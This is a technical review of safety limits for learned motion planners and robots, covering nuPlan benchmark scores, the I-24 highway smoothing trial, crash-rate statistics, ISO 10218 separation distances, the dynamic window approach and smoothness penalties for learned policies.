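score = M · (5·C + 5·P + 4·L + 2·K) / 16

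C stands for time to collision, P for progress, L for keeping to the speed limit and K for comfort. M is a product of factors that drop to zero or one half for serious failures, such as a collision the car caused or driving against traffic. Comfort has so little weight that a car that fails it completely in every scene can still score 87.5. The score does not include string stability.

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that plain IDM scored 77 in reactive traffic, while the best learned planner they tested scored 72. Their own planner, PDM-Closed, scored 92 without any learning. It combines five target speeds, from 20 to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions across the lane, and uses IDM to turn each combination into a plan. It then simulates the 15 plans for 4 s, assuming other road users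 keep a constant velocity, and picks the plan with the best mix of safety, progress and comfort. If even that plan leads to a collision within 2 s, the car makes an emergency stop.

IDM therefore supplies the options that PDM-Closed chooses from, but the 2-second check is what limits the car. That check suits city speeds. At 15 m/s, about the highest speed in nuPlan, a stationary obstacle 2 s ahead is 30 m away, and a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in 14 m. At 30 m/s, the obstacle is 60 m away and the car needs 56 m to stop, which leaves almost no time to react.

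A hybrid version won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. It added a learned correction only to the part of the plan more than 2 s ahead. The simulated car steers and brakes using only the first 2 s, so the correction improved the predicted path without changing how the car drove.

### CaRL comes close

A purely learned planner almost caught up in 2025. For *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues trained a small network by reinforcement learning on 500 million simulated samples. Earlier rewards often took the desired speed and position from a rule-based planner, which limited the network to roughly that planner's performance. CaRL's reward is mainly the share of the route completed. A collision ends the run, and lesser violations such as speeding reduce the reward.

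The table gives scores on Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes. The last row comes from a list in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026).

| Planner | Type | Non-reactive traffic | IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCNN, best learned planner in the 2023 test | Learned | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| CaRL | Learned | 91.3 | 90.6 |
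| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned, plus rules | 94.3 | 92.9 |

CaRL was the best purely learned planner in the comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, but it scored 1.5 points below PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic. The one planner that scored higher than PDM-Closed combines learning with rules. CaRL completed more of its routes than PDM-Closed but caused more collisions. It takes 14 ms per decision, compared with 104 ms for PDM-Closed.

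CaRL also scored 64 in CARLA, a different simulator with its own routes and scoring formula. A rule-based planner scored 73 there, helped by advance information about each scenario. The 64 is not comparable with any number in the table.

Even the planners with the best nuPlan scores cause many collisions. The published collision scores in non-reactive traffic imply that CaRL caused a collision in at least 29 of the 1,118 scenes, and PDM-Closed in at least 21. The scenes total only 4.7 hours. They come from selected types of situation, so this collision rate does not apply to ordinary driving, but it shows that a score above 90 is far from a safety guarantee.

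### Did IDM traffic favour IDM planners?

In reactive traffic, PDM-Closed plans with the same formula that drives the cars around it, so it may find them unusually easy to handle.

However, the traffic cannot explain most of the lead, because PDM-Closed also scored 93 among cars that replayed human driving. A likelier explanation is that it picks its plans with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's own, which helps in both kinds of traffic.

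IDM traffic does differ from the recordings, though. Dauner and colleagues also replayed the human driver's trajectory, which scored 94 among the recorded cars but only 80 among IDM cars. The human driver had reacted to what the recorded cars did, and a replay cannot adjust when the IDM cars do something else.

In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the IDM cars with a learned traffic model and retested eight planners on two sets of scenes, one random and one difficult.

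| Planner | Type | Random, IDM traffic | Random, learned traffic | Difficult, IDM traffic | Difficult, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 72.4 | 70.8 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| RasterModel | Learned | 68.6 | 66.3 | 52.4 | 51.1 |
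| Replay of the human driver | Recording | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The rule-based planners lost points, while four of the five learned planners, all but RasterModel, gained. Peng and colleagues conclude that the rule-based planners had profited from the simplified traffic. On the random scenes, PDM-Closed lost only one point and still came first. On the difficult scenes, it lost almost eight points and fell behind two learned planners. Look points out that the difficult scenes were chosen because PDM-Closed did badly in them. This makes its rank there look worse, but it does not explain why its score fell when only the traffic changed.

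The new traffic is more realistic by several measures, including a distribution of times to collision that is much closer to the recordings. But it may favour learned planners in turn. Only the cars most likely to interact with the tested car react to it, and the rest replay their recorded movements. A planner that imitates human drivers fits well into such a scene, and the replayed human driver gained more than 17 points on both sets. Diffusion Planner also uses the same type of network as the traffic model. Peng and colleagues did not test CaRL in this traffic.

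A tester can reduce this dependence by running every planner in several kinds of traffic and reporting its lowest score. By that standard, PDM-Closed still leads on the random scenes, and Diffusion Planner is slightly ahead on the difficult ones (68.8 to 67.3).

### Textbook planners on a learned model's perception

In nuPlan, every planner receives the exact position of each car. Look tested rule-based planners that had to rely instead on the imperfect perception of UniAD, a learned system that turns camera images into a driving plan. Look kept UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced only its planner, with each of sixteen hand-written ones in turn. Each combines one of four textbook methods for finding a path with one of four for choosing how the car moves along it.

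The tests used HUGSIM, which renders realistic camera images from recorded drives and adds other cars. Over 436 scenarios, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher, with the best reaching 41.8, and the other seven scored lower.

| Added car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner | Gain and standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 | +18.8 ± 4.2 |
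| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 | +17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 | +15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Driving in the same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 | +10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Steering at the tested car | 13.9 | 12.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

UniAD's planner hit another car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so UniAD's planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the test cannot show whether perception or planning was to blame.

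The textbook planner brought no improvement against cars that steered at it. It checks its plan against UniAD's forecasts, which do not predict that the other car will turn, so the outcome depends on timing. In the worst cases, UniAD's planner drove faster and had already passed when the other car arrived, while the textbook planner had not. A car-following limit has a similar weakness, because it does not respond to a car in the next lane until that car has moved in.

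None of the sixteen planners is IDM, so the result is only indirect evidence about car-following formulas. Most of the planners can steer around an obstacle, and the largest gain came from steering around stationary cars. The four planners most like a car-following model keep a fixed path and control only the speed. They averaged 29.4, below UniAD's planner, because they hardly accelerated from the starting speed and covered little of the route. The study supports explicit collision checks on a learned system's perception more than any particular acceleration law.

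### A hundred learned controllers on a highway

Road trials are necessary because simulators also only model a car's brakes and sensors. The largest road trial of learned traffic smoothing is the I-24 experiment near Nashville, described in the first section. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) describe how they prepared the experiment's 100 Nissan Rogues for the morning rush hour in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*.

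The controllers trained in a one-lane simulator behind a car that replayed speeds recorded on the same highway. IDM vehicles represented the human drivers behind, with settings chosen to make waves grow. These settings are string-unstable at 10 m/s by the criterion derived earlier, whose left side is 0.30 and right side is 0.36.

In an early design, the network chose the acceleration directly, between −3 and 1.5 m/s². A written rule overrode it and braked at 3 m/s² whenever the gap fell to

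6 s · [v · (1 + 4/30) + 1 m/s − v_l]

Another rule made the car accelerate when the gap exceeded 120 m or 6 s, whichever was longer. For a car at 30 m/s, the braking rule takes effect 210 m behind a stationary car, which leaves enough room to stop because braking at 3 m/s² takes 150 m. Behind a leader also driving at 30 m/s, it takes effect at a gap of 30 m. If that leader then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 56 m, and the follower hits it because it still needs 150 m to stop. The braking rule therefore covers slow traffic but not an emergency stop. Jang and colleagues call it a soft constraint and note that the real cars had other safety systems.

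The policies exploited loopholes in the reward and the rules. With the first rewards, simulated cars crashed to avoid further penalties. A later version stopped crashing but stayed at the largest gap the rules allowed, so the team added a penalty for long gaps.

In the version that went on the road, the network adjusted only two settings of the car's own adaptive cruise control, the maximum speed and the time gap (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 s). It no longer set the acceleration and did not receive the distance to the leader; the factory system kept that distance. This let the team use a hundred ordinary cars and rely on the manufacturer's safety functions. After drivers complained about comfort, the software also kept the speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and always between 20 and 73 mph.

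On the Monday of the trial, five cars were testing the learned controller when a fault set their target speed to 59 mph while they stood still. A controller with direct command of the engine could have driven into the car ahead, but the factory system still controlled the gap. The next day's software included new limits on the target speed.

The trial is therefore evidence that a learned policy can work inside a limit it cannot override. It gives little information about a policy that controls the brakes itself. The factory system's formula is secret, so it is not a written limit in the sense used here. Field tests have also found many such systems string-unstable.

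### What the trial measured

More than 80 cars used the learned controllers on the Wednesday and Thursday, and 100 on the Friday. On the Thursday, the server that supplied target speeds responded slowly or not at all. The team could not observe the same traffic on I-24 without the controlled cars, and judged that traffic varied too much from day to day to compare days directly.

The researchers instead used 276 roadside cameras to compare vehicles at different distances behind the nearest controlled car. Close behind a controlled car, speeds varied less and estimated fuel use was lower. For slower traffic on the Friday, they also measured the spread of speeds and accelerations as an area on a graph of the two. This area was about 16% smaller within 300 m of a controlled car than between 300 and 600 m.

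These differences fit a smoothing effect, but some of the pattern could appear even if the controllers had no effect. Vehicles close behind a controlled car were also slower on average. In dense traffic, cars are slower and closer together, so the nearest controlled car is usually closer too.

Another problem with the fuel measure is that it records consumption per second, not per kilometre. A car that burns 1.0 g/s at 10 m/s uses 100 g per kilometre, while one that burns 1.6 g/s at 20 m/s uses 80 g. Lower consumption per second among slower cars therefore does not prove that they used less fuel for the same journey. The fuel values are also model estimates. Such estimates can be checked by validating and calibrating the energy model, and *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) describes doing this with a Toyota RAV4 on a test stand.

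Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Their 9% energy saving comes from a simulation in which 4% of the vehicles were controlled. On the highway, the controlled cars accounted for only about 1% of the data recorded over the whole week in both directions. Some later descriptions are less careful. *Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025), for example, mentions lower energy consumption "for all drivers", which the road data does not establish.

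The trial also doesn't show whether learning was necessary. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) analysed a single car that ran a hand-written controller during the same experiment and found that it also reduced speed oscillations.

An earlier experiment had a clearer comparison because it observed the same drivers on the same track before and after the control was turned on. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), about twenty people drove around a circular track until waves formed, and then one car switched to wave-damping control. According to Jang and colleagues, the variation in speed fell by 50 to 80%. However, a closed circle without lane changes is much simpler than a highway.

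A future highway trial could come closer to this by switching the controllers on and off in random blocks of time. Recordings of ordinary traffic would also help show how much calm and rough days differ. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of weekday rush-hour recordings from the same cameras.

### Rare events

Neither the benchmarks nor the trial can show that serious crashes are rare enough. If crashes occur independently at a rate of r per kilometre, the probability of driving D kilometres without one is e^(−r·D), which falls to 5% when r·D is about 3. Driving D kilometres without a crash therefore rules out only rates above about 3/D, with 95% confidence.

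The controlled cars in the Nashville trial covered roughly 9,000 km on the monitored stretch, judging by the amount of camera data. Even with no crashes, that distance would rule out only a crash rate above one per 3,000 km. To show that fatal crashes occur less than once per 100 million km, a fleet would have to drive 300 million km without one. That would take a hundred cars 60 years if each drove 50,000 km a year. One fatal crash along the way would raise the required distance to about 470 million km.

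The calculation also assumes that the software and driving conditions stay the same. A major update can make earlier mileage less relevant, and any amount of driving in dry weather provides little evidence of how the controller performs on ice.

Testers can learn more quickly from hard braking and safety filter corrections, which happen more often than crashes. A hundred such events are enough to estimate their rate to within about 20%. But the link between corrections and crashes is uncertain. For example, a filter that assumes too much grip may rarely intervene and still fail in an emergency stop on a wet road.

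Simulation can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times to estimate the probability of a crash once that situation occurs. Road data are needed to estimate how often it occurs. If a car cuts in and immediately makes an emergency stop once per 10 million km, and the controller crashes in 20% of simulated cases, this situation causes one crash per 50 million km. Adding the crash rates for all known situations gives an estimate of the total rate.

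The estimate covers only the situations that someone has included. The nuPlan dataset, for instance, contains no night driving or heavy rain, and planners tested on it never have to deal with a missed detection. Formal verification can check states that no test run reaches, but only within its assumed model of the road and the car.

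## Applying the same limits to robots other than cars

Most robots have no lane and no single leader, so only part of the car-following template applies to them. The safe-distance inequality still applies, because it only compares the distance a machine needs to stop with the distance available. IDM's gap term makes a vehicle settle at a set distance behind another, which robot arms and delivery robots are not built to do. The usual string stability analysis compares each vehicle with the one directly ahead, so it needs an ordered line. Warehouse vehicles queueing along a marked route form such a line and could use the car formulas almost unchanged. Drone formations also have known neighbours, and Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested their neural certificates on such formations.

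### Robot arms near people

In speed and separation monitoring, a robot arm slows down as a person comes closer, so that it has stopped before the person can reach it. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gave a formula for the required distance in 2016. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, moved the formula into a binding annex. The protective distance is

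S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The example in the table uses settings from *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026). The arm moves towards a person at v = 1 m/s, reacts after Δt = 0.15 s and brakes at B = 2.5 m/s². The person walks towards the arm at v_h = 1.6 m/s. The two position errors come from a different robot, described below.

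| Term | Meaning | Closest term for a car | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h = v_h·(Δt + v/B) | Distance the person covers until the arm stops | −v_l²/(2B_l) | 0.88 m |
| S_r = v·Δt | Distance the arm covers before braking | v·Δt | 0.15 m |
| S_s = v²/(2B) | Distance the arm covers while braking | v²/(2B) | 0.20 m |
| C | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | s0 | 0.25 m |
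| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | None | 0.15 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | None | 0.01 m |
| S_p | Protective distance | s | 1.64 m |

The main difference from the car inequality is that the other party's movement can increase the required distance. A car needs a smaller gap because its leader keeps moving forward while braking, but a person may walk towards the robot. In this example, the person's movement accounts for more than half of the distance. The formula also includes position errors, which a car designer has to add separately.

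Solving for v gives the counterpart of Gipps' safe speed:

v_max = √(v_h² + (B·Δt)² + 2B·(d − C)) − B·Δt − v_h

where d is the measured distance minus the two position errors. At a measured distance of 1 m, the arm may move at 0.40 m/s. Without the position errors, it could move at 0.56 m/s. Below 0.65 m it has to stand still.

Assuming that the person is always approaching slows the arm. If it could rely on the person standing still, it could move at 1.4 m/s at the same distance. Parma and colleagues built a control barrier function that uses the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict the smallest distance between person and arm while the arm brakes. In simulated runs of 15,000 s, an arm using the standard formula completed 41 laps of its task, and one using their preferred controller completed 789. Part of the gain comes from letting the arm leave its planned path slightly,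 which the standard version could not do.

The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant, and C has to cover any error. Suppose a person stands still 0.60 m from the arm, which is just enough for an arm moving at 1 m/s to stop with 0.25 m to spare. If the person then steps towards it, accelerating at 3 m/s², the two touch after about 0.43 s, while the arm is still moving at 0.3 m/s. Parma and colleagues write that their method mathematically guarantees safety, but in their test on a real arm, the barrier became negative when a person approached quickly, and at times the arm was still moving towards the person. They suggest increasing C to allow for such errors, but that would reduce the extra speed.

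Learned vision can supply the person's position, but it makes the reaction time and the position error much larger. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) compared four kinds of network on a robot that tightened screws next to a worker. The table shows two of them, and its second column gives the longest time from a person's appearance until the robot had slowed down.

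| Sensing | Response time | Walking distance in that time | Depth error | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that locates joints | 0.31 s | 0.49 m | 0.21 m | 22.8 s |
| Network that outlines body parts | 0.81 s | 1.30 m | 0.15 m | 22.8 s |
| Laser scanner | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 27.0 s |
| None, constant low speed | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 35.1 s |

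Both networks saved about 15% of the time compared with a laser scanner. The trial had one person and one task, and Bricher and Müller describe it as a feasibility study. They calculated the position errors from average offsets and standard deviations, so the error in a single reading can exceed the value in the table. They found that one of the networks did not detect the person in some poses, which Z_d does not cover.

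The standard does not cover many robots that meet people outside factories. Hartmann and colleagues list household products and service robots for the public among the exclusions in the 2025 edition. Designers of these robots can still use the formula, but would have to justify its values themselves.

### Mobile robots and the dynamic window

A wheeled robot can avoid an obstacle by steering as well as by braking, so its limit has to cover turning too. *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1996) proposed a method that is still widely used. At each step, the program lists the combinations of forward and turning speed that the robot can reach within a short time. It discards any that would leave the robot unable to stop before hitting something on the resulting curve. It then picks the remaining combination that scores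 best for progress, speed and distance from obstacles. The robot RHINO used this method to drive among people at up to 0.95 m/s.

With a reaction time of Δt and an obstacle at distance d along the curve, the stopping condition is

v·Δt + v²/(2B) ≤ d

This condition is the car inequality with a stationary leader and no s0. Suppose a robot travels at 0.3 m/s, can accelerate and brake at 2 m/s², and decides every 0.1 s. By its next decision, it can reach any speed from 0.1 to 0.5 m/s. If an obstacle is 5 cm ahead on the curve, the condition rules out speeds above 0.29 m/s.

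A learned policy can work inside this check without replacing it. In *D3DWA*, Jooyandeh, Kobayashi and Uranishi (2026) let a network choose only the weights in the score and how many seconds ahead the planner predicts. The planner still generated the paths and checked them for collisions. In simulation, the robot reached all eight goals with the network and between two and six with each of three fixed settings. The failures were timeouts, so the network made the robot better at getting through narrow spaces, but there is no evidence that it made the robot safer. On the real robot, D3DWA and an older learned method both completed all three courses, with one attempt per course for each method.

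The network can only select look-ahead times of 2 s or more. At its top speed of 0.4 m/s, the robot covers 80 cm in 2 s but needs only about 8 cm to stop, including the distance it travels during one decision interval. The network therefore cannot choose a look-ahead time too short for the robot to stop before a stationary obstacle, as long as the planner rejects every path that hits one within that time.

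When obstacles can move, a safety guarantee has to define what the robot is responsible for. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved that controllers modelled on the dynamic window satisfy several such definitions, even with bounded errors in sensors and motors. One definition, "passive safety", means that the robot has always stopped before any collision, and its proof only needs a maximum speed for the obstacles. Speed and separation monitoring gives the same guarantee for robot arms, so a person can still walk into a stationary arm.

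A passively safe robot may stop in front of a vehicle that can no longer avoid it. The stricter "passive friendly safety" also leaves the other party enough room to stop. Suppose a robot drives at 1 m/s towards a forklift approaching at 3 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 s and brakes at 2 m/s², so it stops after 0.6 s and 0.35 m, while the forklift covers 1.8 m. Passive safety therefore requires about 2.2 m. If the forklift driver reacts only once the robot has stopped, takes 1 s and also brakes at 2 m/s², the forklift needs another 5.3 m, so passive friendly safety requires 7.4 m. To apply the stricter rule, the robot's designer has to know how well forklifts brake, much as a car's designer has to assume a value for B_l.

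### Smooth motion from learned policies

Learned policies often make robots move jerkily, and training them only to complete the task can make this worse. *SmoothVLA* (2026) measured the jerk of a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Average jerk rose by 7% after further reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for completing the task.

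The usual remedy is an action-smoothness penalty in the reward. According to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), this has been the prevailing method for walking robots that train in simulation. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three versions. If u_t is the action at step t, they subtract a multiple of the square of one of these differences:

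u_t − u_{t−1}

u_t − 2u_{t−1} + u_{t−2}

u_t − 3u_{t−1} + 3u_{t−2} − u_{t−3}

The paper calls the penalty on the third difference between successive actions a jerk penalty, but that name is accurate only when the action is a position. For a car whose action is an acceleration, the penalty on the first difference already penalises jerk. The third-difference penalty gave the smoothest actions in all four simulated tasks. The table compares it with no penalty, and lower roughness is better.

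| Task | Reward without and with penalty | Roughness without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Running (HalfCheetah) | 1,052 and 725 | 6.8 and 1.4 |
| Hopping (Hopper) | 1,977 and 1,379 | 8.0 and 1.8 |
| Reaching (Reacher) | −6 and −5 | 0.16 and 0.10 |
| Landing (LunarLander) | 204 and 230 | 2.5 and 1.1 |

The running and hopping robots lost about 30% of their reward, although Ahmed and colleagues call the drop in performance modest. The size of the hopping robot's loss is uncertain because its results varied so much between training runs.

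The shape of the penalty also matters. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) instead gives a legged robot a bonus that shrinks exponentially with the size of each change in action. This keeps the term bounded but does little to discourage the largest changes, because once a change is large, making it larger barely reduces the bonus further. If the bonus shrinks with a scale of 0.1, for example, a change of 0.5 already removes 99% of it.

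A limit on the commands works regardless of what the policy has learned. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (Osa and Ota, 2026) places such a limit between a learned policy and a real two-armed robot. A short program moves the commanded position towards the policy's target and bounds the commanded acceleration by limiting the change in the command's speed to a fixed amount per step. Osa and Ota wanted the robot to keep moving while its network calculated the next actions, but doing so makes the commands less smooth. The table shows results for the hardest of three tasks, storing a pen, with 30 attempts per version.

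| Version | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot waits for the network | 30% | 52.6 s |
| Robot moves while the network calculates | 63% | 33.4 s |
| The same, with the acceleration limit | 70% | 38.6 s |
| With the limit, skipping actions when predictions agree | 83% | 34.4 s |
| With the limit, skipping actions throughout | 0% | Not applicable |

Most of the improvement came from letting the robot move during the calculation instead of waiting for it to finish, and the limit itself added only two successes in 30 attempts. The limit mattered more for a larger network, OpenVLA-OFT. The robot using that network succeeded in eight of ten attempts with the limit, but without it the robot oscillated severely when it moved during the calculation and could not complete the task reliably.

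As with a car, capping acceleration can make the arm overshoot when the policy suddenly commands a stop. The cap also does not limit jerk separately, since acceleration can switch from one extreme to the other within a step.

A jerk-limited trajectory generator closes that gap. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GROOVE*, describe one called Ruckig, which calculates the fastest motion to a target within limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. They point out that such a generator works from start and end states, whereas a learned policy's intermediate path may matter too. Their own method adjusts each batch of commands to reduce jerk while keeping the path within a small distance of the original. In 50 paired trials on a real arm, it reduced jerk by 16% in translation and 19% in rotation, and the rate of change in the motor currents by 29%. The method minimises jerk but doesn't set a maximum,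 and its guarantees cover the commands, not the arm's physical motion.

Smoother braking requires more distance from people. In the earlier example, the arm stops from 1 m/s in 0.4 s once it brakes. If a generator limits jerk to 25 m/s³ at the start and end of braking, the arm takes 0.5 s to stop and travels 5 cm farther. The person covers another 16 cm in the extra 0.1 s, so the protective distance grows from 1.64 to 1.85 m.

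Measured jerk is also hard to compare between robots. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) reports that a new training method reduced a real arm's average jerk from 87.8 to 46.3 m/s³. The lower figure is still about thirty times what is comfortable in a car, but the calculation takes differences of recorded positions three times without smoothing, which amplifies noise. A stationary arm would appear to have a typical jerk of 3.6 m/s³ if its position were recorded 20 times a second with random errors of 0.1 mm.

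### Where the analogy fails

For a car in a lane, the main danger is ahead and braking is the right response, but people can approach a robot arm from any side. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* explains that a controller generally has to calculate the protective distance between each part of the robot and each part of the person's body. Moving away from one person may also bring the arm closer to another. In simulations by Parma and colleagues, a controller that was free to dodge completed the most laps, but it reached only 63% of its intended positions and swung into the operator's workspace.

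A robot that must stand still within 0.65 m of a person can't hand over a tool. The standard therefore has a separate method for tasks that require contact, power and force limiting, which limits how hard the contact can be. Hartmann and colleagues explain that this method distinguishes between clamping a body part and striking one that can move away, and has reference limits for 29 body regions. Bricher and Müller measured contact forces for a screwing task and derived speed limits from 0.05 m/s near the head to 0.2 m/s near the thighs. These speed limits depend on the tool and the arm's posture, so they don't transfer to other tasks.

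The stopping calculation is still useful for contact with a stationary object if the final speed is a permitted contact speed v_c instead of zero:

v ≤ √(v_c² + 2B·d)

With a permitted contact speed v_c = 0.1 m/s and a braking deceleration B = 2.5 m/s², an arm 5 cm from a workpiece may move at up to 0.51 m/s, ignoring reaction time. This limits the speed at first contact but not how hard the arm presses afterwards.

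The limits fail most seriously on robots that cannot always stop safely. A walking robot that freezes its joints in mid-step falls over. In a common simplified model, a robot moving at speed v with its centre of mass at height h can come to rest only by placing a foot v·√(h/g) ahead of that centre, where g is gravitational acceleration. At 1 m/s and a height of 0.9 m, that is 30 cm. If an object occupies that spot, the robot needs further steps, which a stopping distance based on braking alone does not include. Smoothness limits can also hinder recovery from a push, which requires abrupt movements. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* notes that filtering a policy's actions significantly weakens its response to disturbances.

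A multirotor drone can stop in the air only while it has power to hover, so switching off the motors cannot be its emergency action. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so it has to circle while it waits. At 15 m/s and a bank angle of 45°, the circle has a radius of 23 m, so waiting safely requires a clear space at least 46 m across, plus the wingspan.

For these robots, a safety filter needs a backup manoeuvre other than full braking, and it must end in a state the robot can maintain, such as standing, hovering or circling. The filter by Xu and colleagues already works this way for cars, with standstill as the final state. The designer must also prove that the robot can always complete the manoeuvre in the space available, which is much harder for a walking robot on uneven ground than for a car in a lane.
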